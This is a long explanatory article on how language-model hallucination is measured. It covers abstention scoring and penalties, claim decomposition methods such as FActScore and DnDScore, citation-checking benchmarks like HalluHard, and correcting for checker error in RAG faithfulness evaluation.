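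But the rates don't measure how much either model knows. Suppose LFM3-1.7B answered only 5% of the questions correctly. It would be wrong on 8% of the other 95%, or 7.6% of all questions, so about 60% of the answers it gave would be wrong. The equivalent figure for Fable 5.2 is about 13%, ignoring partial answers. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs this percentage, which can't be calculated from the hallucination rate alone.

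### Why guessing pays

Accuracy gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero. An OpenAI preprint from September 2025 compares language models scored this way to students who guess on a hard exam, and Jackson and colleagues cite it as a reason for penalizing errors. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues prove formally that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule, whatever the model believes. If a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, answering earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Answering also scores higher on average at any other chance above zero.

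"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential evaluations and finds that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. WildBench has a model judge score responses from 1 to 10. A response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with some problems, such as hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An admission of ignorance could therefore score below a response that contains an invented fact.

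They doubt that another specialised hallucination test would help much, because a model that abstains more often may do better on that test but will lose points on most of the others.

### Errors on facts seen once

Scoring helps explain why models still guess after the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues have a separate argument for why guessing starts in pretraining, based on the relation between writing true statements and recognising them.

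Take a set of plausible statements, some valid (V) and the rest errors (E). Now make up a recognition test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The theorem is

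err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of items it misclassifies on the recognition test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ measures a mild kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the frequency of those statements in the training text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if δ were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

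For example, suppose a model's training data doesn't include a person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each day gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the 99.7% error rate of a model that picks a day at random.

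For many such facts at once, the bound depends on the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. In a model of arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, the following holds with probability at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, 364 for birthdays. In the earlier example, where 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a billion training examples and δ = 0 make the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least about 19%. With only a million examples, the bound falls below 8%.

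The reasoning behind the singleton rate comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. In the birthday example, roughly a fifth of later questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model gives that reply only about as often as it appears in the text.

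The bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining and does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as measured by δ. Kalai and colleagues expect well-trained chatbots to depart from calibration in this way. The bound also does not explain some hallucinations. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, on publishers' sites and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores such facts poorly.

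### Stating the penalty in the question

With a penalty for errors, guessing no longer always raises a model's average score. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, where t is between 0 and 1. A model that maximizes its average score should answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t. Scoring abstentions at 0 and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error creates the same incentive.

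With t = 0.75, the penalty L is 3. If a model's confidence in an answer is 60%, its expected score is 0.6 for answering and 0.75 for abstaining, so it should abstain. It should also abstain in the penalty version, where the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering and 0 for abstaining. At 80% confidence, answering is better in both versions, with an expected score of 0.8 against 0.75 without the penalty and 0.2 against 0 with it.

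AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to L = 1 and a threshold of 50%. The choice of L can reverse the verdict on a model. Fable 5.2's answers on version 1.1 would score about 79 − 36 = 43 with L = 3, but about 79 − 108 = −29 with L = 9, which is lower than the 0 it would get for withholding every answer. However, the model was not told about those penalties and might have abstained more often if it had been.

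Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Human exams have long penalized errors, and students usually know the rule and adjust their guessing to it. If an evaluator hides the penalty from a model, the test partly measures whether the model's default caution happens to match it. AA-Omniscience discloses its scoring rule only in part, since its instructions state a preference for abstention but do not quantify it.

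Stating the rule had a large effect on GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told it to make its best guess on SimpleQA, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. But its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred and got only about six more right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

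The main experiment, in February 2026, tested whether scoring rules would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations. It used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method for reducing hallucinations was a consistency check, in which the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

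| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

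With L = 0 and no stated rule, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowered it for every model. The check raised the score whenever the prompt stated the rule, but this comparison slightly favors open rubrics. At L = 0, the stated rule is never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The improvement in that case comes from better guessing rather than fewer guesses.

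A hidden penalty of 1 was also enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models. Stating the rule mainly helped the models without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check still guessed so often that their scores were negative, even though the prompt stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The experiment measured only the incentive and did not test whether training a model on open rubrics would make it hallucinate less elsewhere.

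### Objections to penalties

As models gain knowledge and search tools, their accuracy on hard questions has risen fast. The best model on AA-Omniscience scored 39% in November 2025, and Fable 5.2 now scores 79% on the version without the easiest questions. Abstention still matters because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, some questions will always lack a findable answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. As long as a test includes such questions, scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing over abstaining.

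The size of the penalty is harder to decide. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little damage, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could kill someone, so no single value of L suits both. Jackson and colleagues consider a penalty of half a point for future versions of AA-Omniscience. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0. Kalai and colleagues would rather test each model at several penalties and see whether it abstains more as the penalty rises.

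Real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. The usual tests don't either, which Kalai and colleagues accept as an advantage of those tests. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine expects it to understand, without being told, that a wrong dose is worse than no answer. A model could adjust perfectly to stated penalties and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Stating a penalty also gives the model an instruction, so a poor score may reflect a failure to follow that instruction as well as poor judgement about what the model knows.

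Another option is to ask models how confident they are and compare their replies with their accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports this comparison as a calibration error. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, although every answer is false, while a model that answers every question correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error and never hallucinates. However, under definitions that count only confident errors, the first model would not be hallucinating either.

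All the scores in this section also treat a response as either an answer or an abstention. A hedged answer such as "I would guess 1927" falls between the two, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme has no category for it.

### Asking the same question again

A model that invents an answer often invents a different one the next time, which is why the consistency check works. OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times each and found almost no variation in their net scores, but a stable score can hide this inconsistency because a model can miss different questions each time and still get the same total.

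For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Staff then annotated by hand several chatbots' repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged the responses on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency meant giving materially the same answer over time and across different wordings.

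Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Inconsistency was rarer, though one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Several of these faults would be hard to detect by comparing responses with a single stored answer. For example, "You need photo ID to vote" may be right for one election and wrong for another. A chatbot can also be consistent without being accurate, for instance by repeating last year's figure every day.

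In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind test of repeated answers that uses elementary tasks instead of factual recall. Its 544 prompts are in groups of four closely related variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, and solved every group when they needed only one success in four attempts. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, they solved 85.8% of the groups on average. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4%.

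These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than it did on text.

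## Long answers: splitting text into claims and checking each one

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, so most tests of long answers split the text into claims, check each one and report the share that the evidence supports. The way a test splits the text can change the score considerably.

### One biography, step by step

Suppose a user asks about Ada Brenner, an invented botanist, and a model replies:

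"Ada Brenner was a Swiss botanist. She was born in Basel in 1901 and studied at the University of Zurich. Her beautifully written field guide came out in 1938 and sold out within a week."

A language model splits the reply into nine claims. Some of them, such as "She was born in Basel", are unclear on their own, so the model replaces pronouns with the name. It discards the claim that the field guide is beautifully written, because no source could settle that. It searches for evidence on the remaining eight and finds an encyclopedia entry on Brenner. A checker, usually another language model, then compares each claim with the entry.

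| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ada Brenner was Swiss | Supported |
| Ada Brenner was a botanist | Supported |
| Ada Brenner was born in Basel | Not supported: the entry gives Bern |
| Ada Brenner was born in 1901 | Supported |
| Ada Brenner studied at the University of Zurich | Supported |
| Ada Brenner wrote a field guide | Supported |
| Ada Brenner's field guide came out in 1938 | Supported |
| Ada Brenner's field guide sold out within a week | Not supported: the entry does not mention sales |

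Six of the eight claims have support, so factual precision is 75%. If the evaluator had kept the opinion about the writing and counted it as unsupported, the score would be six of nine, or 67%. If the evaluator had left out both the opinion and the sales claim, which the entry neither confirms nor contradicts, the score would be six of seven, or 86%. The procedure checks only what the reply states, so a false implication would not affect any of these scores.

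### FActScore and F1@K

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this procedure popular with FActScore, which they tested on biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, with Wikipedia as the reference. If a response has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

factual precision = S / (S + N)

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over all its responses, excluding abstentions. Suppose a model writes the Brenner biography and a second one with only two claims, both true. Its FActScore is the average of 75% and 100%, or 87.5%. Pooling the claims would give eight of ten, or 80%. Because the average counts each response equally, a model whose shortest responses are its most accurate scores higher than it would if the claims were pooled.

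The FActScore software can apply a length penalty to keep models from gaining by writing very little. When a response has fewer than ten claims, the penalty multiplies its score by e^(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of claims. This lowers the Brenner biography from 75% to 58% and the two-claim biography from 100% to about 2%.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with length differently. Their test, LongFact, asks for long answers on 38 topics, and their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), looks for evidence through Google Search instead of relying on Wikipedia. They score the results with F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want:

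- Precision: P = S / (S + N)
- Recall: R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

With K = 10, the Brenner biography has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1@10 is 0.9 / 1.35, or 67%. The two-claim biography has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.2, so it gets 33%. A rambling biography with 20 supported and 20 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it also gets 67%, despite having ten times as many errors as the Brenner biography.

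The choice of K can affect the score more than the errors do. Jerry Wei and colleagues used K = 64, the median number of claims in the responses they tested, and K = 178, the maximum. At K = 64, the Brenner biography's score drops to 17%. Any K supported claims, however trivial, give full "recall" in this formula. This differs from factual recall because nobody lists the facts that the answer should contain.

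These tests no longer challenge the best models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact is only about 1%, even without web search, and attributes this partly to the benchmark's topics, which websites tend to cover thoroughly. Many researchers still use SAFE as a checker, but it runs five searches for each claim and reads only the short snippets that the search service returns. It may therefore reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

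Later methods replaced different parts of the procedure. VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) extracts only claims that a source could confirm or refute, so its denominator excludes opinions like the one about Brenner's writing. HalluHard's checker reads whole documents.

### Where splitting goes wrong

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the possible faults with one sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was actually an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer. The table shows how four ways of splitting the sentence score against those facts.

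| Split | Claims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Too few claims | mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Claims too large | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Invented claims | the complete four, plus engineer and dancer | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The last split happens to give the right score, but it includes two claims the model never made, one true and one false.

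To see how much this matters, Wanner and colleagues used several methods to split the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected. Most prompt a language model with examples of sentences that people have split. One of these also gives the model an analysis of the sentence's grammar. Another method, PredPatt, extracts phrases from the sentence's grammatical structure, and a language model then turns them into sentences.

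Wanner and colleagues also proposed DecompScore, which scores the splitting by the average number of claims per text that the original sentence supports. A language model checks whether the sentence supports each claim, not whether the claim is true. For Babbage, the complete split scores 4, the split with too few claims scores 1 and the one with large claims scores 2. The split with invented claims also scores 4, because the sentence does not support "engineer" or "dancer".

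All the figures below are averages over the 12 models' biographies.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Claims the sentence supports | DecompScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and event semantics | 43.5 | 96.0% | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 97.2% | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 86.0% | 29.2 | 24.1% |
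| Prompt with grammar | 28.1 | 93.9% | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 20.0 | 33.0% |

The same biographies score from 24.1% to 35.3%. The range is wide mostly because of PredPatt, which produced claims such as "Rights are civil", from a mention of civil rights, and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without PredPatt the range is only 33.0% to 35.3%, even though some of the methods produce twice as many claims as others.

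The models' ranking is fairly stable too. GPT-4 ranks first under every method except PredPatt, where it ranks third, behind ChatGPT and the largest Alpaca model. FActScore's prompt and the method based on Russell rank all 12 models in the same order. Switching to another sensible splitter is therefore unlikely to reverse a large difference between models, but a difference of two or three points between scores from different splitters means little.

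Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding every claim that the original sentence does not support, so that claims the splitter added don't count against the model. This raised the average score with FActScore's prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%, and ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%. Some of the biographies in the collection are actually refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information on a person named...". The splitters divided these into claims too, although FActScore's usual rule would have excluded them as abstentions.

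### Atomic facts and events

In the method with the highest DecompScore, the idea of a minimal claim comes from Bertrand Russell's philosophy of logical atomism, which holds that all facts are built from atomic facts. Each atomic fact is either a property of one thing or a relation between things. "Babbage was a mathematician" states a property, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" states a relation.

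A sentence about an action is harder to divide, because it may involve several participants, a place and a time. In 1967 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that such a sentence describes an event, which can have properties just as a person can. Later "neo-Davidsonian" versions of the theory also separate the participants. "Parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927" becomes:

∃e [move(e) ∧ agent(e, Parliament) ∧ origin(e, Melbourne) ∧ destination(e, Canberra) ∧ time(e, 1927)]

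In words, there was an event e, e was a move, Parliament did the moving, e started in Melbourne, e ended in Canberra, and e took place in 1927. Being a move is a property of the event, and the other conditions relate the event to something else. If a model writes 1936, only the date condition is false, so a checker can locate the error exactly.

Wanner and colleagues split 21 example sentences by hand in this way and put some of them in the prompt for the language model to imitate. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction. FActScore's prompt and the one by Chen and colleagues have different instructions but the same examples, and they produced identical splits of a sentence about the mathematician John Nash.

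Even the best method left some claims undivided. GPT-4 wrote a sentence giving the date and place of Alfred Hitchcock's death, and every method attached the date or the place to the claim that he had died. A checker that finds the date wrong would then reject the whole claim, including the part about his death.

A splitter can raise its DecompScore by repeating claims. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) applied a filter called CORE, which keeps only distinct and informative claims, to the output of the Russell-based method. The average fell from 43.5 claims per biography to 24.0, so much of the method's lead in DecompScore may come from overlapping or trivial claims. The FActScore hardly changed, falling from 33.0% to 32.3%.

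Splitting a sentence completely can even hide an error. Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1911. Suppose a model swaps the years. A complete split gives four claims: Curie won the physics prize, Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911, Curie won the chemistry prize, and Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903. All four are true, so the incorrect sentence scores 100%. The split loses the link between each prize and its year, which the letter e preserves in the logical formula.

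### Claims out of context

The simplest case of lost context is a pronoun. A checker cannot verify "He was a director" without knowing who "he" is. Adding the missing information is called decontextualization, and it can also cause errors. *DNDSCORE* gives the example of a text about Quentin Tarantino that contains the false sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." The sentence includes the true claim that Tarantino is a director. If decontextualizing that claim produces "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", the checker will reject it and the score will not count the true claim.

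Rewriting can also add facts that the original did not contain. One method took a sentence about an actor's role in *Schindler's List* and produced "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland, gained recognition in the mid-1990s." It is then unclear whether the checker should verify his origins or the date of his success. Another method derived the claim that "the mid-1990s" refers to the years around 1995, which is true but gives the model credit for the meaning of an ordinary phrase.

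The paper's solution, DnDScore (for decomposition and decontextualization), gives the checker two versions of each claim. The checker verifies the short version and uses the longer one only to see who or what the claim refers to. For Tarantino, it would verify "He was a director" and use the longer sentence to identify "he".

The table shows the average scores for biographies from the 12 models, split into claims by the Russell-based method. Every row uses the same claims, apart from the added context.

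| What the checker verifies | Context it receives | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Short claim | None | 33.0% |
| Rewritten claim | None | 46.0% |
| Short claim | Original sentence | 41.5% |
| Short claim | Rewritten claim | 46.4% |

Identifying the subject raised the score by 13 points, far more than the differences between the prompted splitting methods. Many of the claims that FActScore counted as unsupported were probably just unclear.

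The order of the steps also affects the score. When the researchers rewrote each sentence first, then split it and gave the checker the rewritten sentence as context, the score rose to 61.5%. Part of that increase may come from repetition. If the rewriting step inserts "the American filmmaker Quentin Tarantino" into two sentences, the splitter can extract his nationality twice, and the model gets credit for it twice. After CORE removed repetitive and uninformative claims, the score was 59.2%, so repetition explains only a small part of the difference. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, so choosing between these procedures requires human verdicts on the same claims.

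### HALoGEN: a different checker for each task

Biographies and computer programs need different units to check and different references to check them against. HALoGEN (Ravichander et al., 2025) has 10,923 prompts in nine domains, including programming, scientific references, biographies and summaries. Each domain has its own automatic splitter and checker. For programs, for example, the unit is a package that the code imports, and the checker looks it up in an index of real packages. For summaries, the reference is the original document.

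Ravichander and colleagues tested 14 models and found that even the best ones hallucinated up to 86% of their claims in some domains. A rate for packages and a rate for biographical claims are not directly comparable, because the units differ so much between domains.

In some of the domains, the right response is to decline. One set of prompts is about meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap, so any description of such a meeting is invented. Fan and colleagues report that larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones on tasks that require an answer, but not necessarily on tasks that require a refusal. A single average over the nine domains would combine two abilities, answering accurately and declining when appropriate.

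### HalluHard: checking whether a citation supports the claim

HalluHard, published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two responses, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three responses. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

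Outside programming, the checker runs two tests on each claim. It first checks whether the cited source exists and whether the model gave its details correctly. It then reads the source, including PDFs, to see whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it says that SimpleQA's answers must not change over time, so the claim fails the second test.

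The checker can search up to five times for each claim and stops when it has enough evidence. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words, and uses them to judge the claim. If it can't reach a verdict, it passes the claim to a language model that can search the web itself.

The published rates are the share of hallucinated claims among the claims that the checker extracts and can verify. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of these three domains and sampled five claims from every response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per domain. In programming, the unit is the whole response, which counts as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import or function.

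These are the results for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
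| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The averages combine error rates per claim in three domains with an error rate per response in the fourth, so Opus's 30.2% is not a share of claims or of responses. Across the three claim-based domains, Opus averages 71.5% without search and 30.6% with it, while GPT-5.2 averages 60.9% and 45.7%. However, search slightly raised GPT-5.2's error rate on legal cases and Opus's on programming. The results predate models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

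Most of the failures come from the second test, which checks whether the cited source supports the claim. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share that the cited source did not support remained much higher, at 29.5% for Opus and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs that the models could not open, while Opus cited more encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap between the two models, so Opus's advantage may partly reflect its choice of sources that were easier to open.

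HalluHard counts a claim as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong paper for it, even if the claim is true. The checker extracts only claims that have a citation, so false claims without one don't count. The HalluHard rate is therefore not a rate of false statements. These rules suit a reader who plans to follow the citations, such as a lawyer preparing a filing.

Fan and colleagues argue that sampling five claims from each response keeps the comparison fair between models that write a lot and models that write little. Sampling does equalize the number of claims checked, but a random sample has the same expected error rate as the whole response. A model can therefore still lower its rate by making only a few safe claims, and HalluHard does not measure what such a response leaves out.

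The follow-up questions allow errors to spread. In the legal, research and medical domains, hallucination rates tended to rise in later responses, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, the rates tended to fall, probably because the users' questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function. A test with single questions would miss both effects.

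### Correcting for the checker's errors

The checkers make mistakes too. Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to judge more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions, which took around ten hours. The students agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. HalluHard's checker matched their agreed verdicts on 87.9% of the claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. HalluHard's checker led the OpenAI model by only about four verdicts, but it cost about a third as much to run.

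If an evaluator knows how often a checker errs, a simple correction is possible. The checker's precision is the share of the claims it flags that really are hallucinations, and its recall is the share of all hallucinations that it flags. (These describe the checker, and are separate from the factual precision and recall of a response.) Then

estimated rate = detected rate × precision / recall

Suppose a checker flags 300 of 1,000 claims, a detected rate of 30%. If its precision is 80%, 240 of the flagged claims are real hallucinations. If its recall is 60%, those 240 are 60% of all hallucinations, so there are 400 in total and the true rate is 40%. With a recall of 90%, the estimate would be about 27%, so the correction can move the rate in either direction.

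Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) applied this formula in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, a study of long answers in 30 languages. They corrected the rate for each language separately because their checker was better in some languages than in others, so the raw rates reflected the checker's weaknesses as well as the models'. They measured hallucination in tokens (words or parts of words). Models produced more hallucinated tokens in languages with a large online presence, mainly because their answers in those languages were longer. The corrected rates did not correlate with the size of a language's online presence.

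The checker's precision and recall must be measured on text similar to the text under test. Islam and colleagues had people annotate responses in five languages to measure them. For the other languages, they used test sets generated by a language model, after finding that both kinds of test set led to similar estimates in the first five.

Precision is particularly hard to carry over from one model to another, because it depends on how common hallucinations are. The checker in the example flags 60% of the 400 hallucinations and wrongly flags 60 of the 600 sound claims, or 10%. Suppose it checks a better model with 100 hallucinations in 1,000 claims. At the same rates, it flags 60 of the hallucinations and 90 of the 900 sound claims, 150 in all, so its precision falls from 80% to 40%. An evaluator who still assumes 80% precision would estimate a hallucination rate of 0.15 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 20%,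 twice the true rate.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their usual correction replaces precision with the false alarm rate, the share of healthy people who test positive:

estimated rate = (detected rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the better model, this gives (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10), or 10%, which is correct. The formula still assumes that the checker's recall and false alarm rate stay the same, which may not be true if the better model's remaining errors are subtler.

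Both formulas need more than an agreement figure, which does not separate false alarms from missed hallucinations. HalluHard's checker disagreed with the students on 12.1% of the claims. It marked 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims about research, made with web search, as unsupported by the cited source. If the checker errs at the same rate on these claims and all its errors are false alarms, the true figure is about 17%. If all are missed hallucinations, it is about 42%.

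## Answers based on a supplied document

When the prompt contains the source document, a checker can compare the answer with it instead of searching for evidence. This applies when a model summarises an article, drafts a memo from a client's files, or answers using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant pages and adds them to the prompt. Most tests of such answers measure faithfulness to the document.

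### Four kinds of checker

Suppose a document reads, "The clinic opened in 2019. Its founder, Dr Osei, left two years later." A model summarises this as "Dr Osei left the clinic in 2021." The summary is faithful, but a checker has to combine two sentences to see that.

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a statement and returns the probability that the passage entails the statement. Developers train it on pairs of short texts that people labelled as entailing, contradictory or neither. SummaC, from 2022, compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the document and combines the results into one score. A typical mistake is to reject a claim like the one about Dr Osei, because neither sentence of the document entails it alone.

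Other checkers compare answers to questions. QuestEval, from 2021, generates questions from the document and the summary, answers them from each text and scores how well the answers match. It might answer "When did Dr Osei leave?" with "2021" from the summary and "two years later" from the document, then wrongly treat the difference as an error. It can miss an error that none of its questions covers. Methods of this kind are also poor at showing which part of a summary is wrong, according to earlier research cited in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024).

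Small checkers trained specifically to judge texts also take a document and a claim and return a score, usually between 0 and 1. MiniCheck is a version of the language model Flan-T5 trained further on synthetic examples. AlignScore builds on an older model, RoBERTa, and UniEval turns the check into a yes-or-no question. Their typical mistake is to change the score when only the wording changes. For example, MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered a summary's score when a rewrite used "not" to express the same content.

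A model judge takes the document, the response and written instructions, and returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. It is the most flexible of the four methods, but it may rely on information from its training instead of on the document. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a basic model judge was competitive with popular specialised detectors on RAG answers, though all of them left ample room for improvement. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues also give their judge, FaithJudge, hallucinations that people have marked in other models' responses to the same article. FaithJudge agrees with human verdicts notably more often than existing automated methods do, but people must first annotate responses to every article.

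### What the automatic scores respond to

Ramprasad and Wallace tested SummaC, QuestEval, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They use "factuality" to mean agreement with the source, or faithfulness. They took summaries and answers from several datasets that people had already labelled, including RAGTruth, which marks the hallucinations in a set of RAG responses.

They first tested how well surface features could predict the human labels. They trained a small neural network on features such as the share of word pairs and names that a summary has in common with its source, the proportion of new words, how much shorter the summary is, and a measure of similarity between sentences. The network did no reasoning about whether the source supported the summary. Summaries that it classified correctly with confidence were labeled easy, those it misclassified with confidence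 were labeled hard, and the rest were labeled medium.

All six checkers did best on the easy summaries and substantially worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC already did much worse on the medium ones. This suggests that the checkers partly rely on the same surface cues as the network. However, human labeling errors may explain some of the decline, because a mislabeled summary would often look like one the network had misclassified.

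Ramprasad and Wallace then edited summaries to see what changed the scores. They used summaries containing an error, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the faulty summaries without changing the facts, for instance by paraphrasing, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. Another edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source.

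A good checker should raise the score after a correction and leave it unchanged after a rewrite. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently did both. QuestEval's scores showed no meaningful rise after the corrections. The other four often raised the score at least as much for the irrelevant sentence as for a correction. Some rise is reasonable because adding a supported sentence increases the supported share of the summary, but the error is still there.

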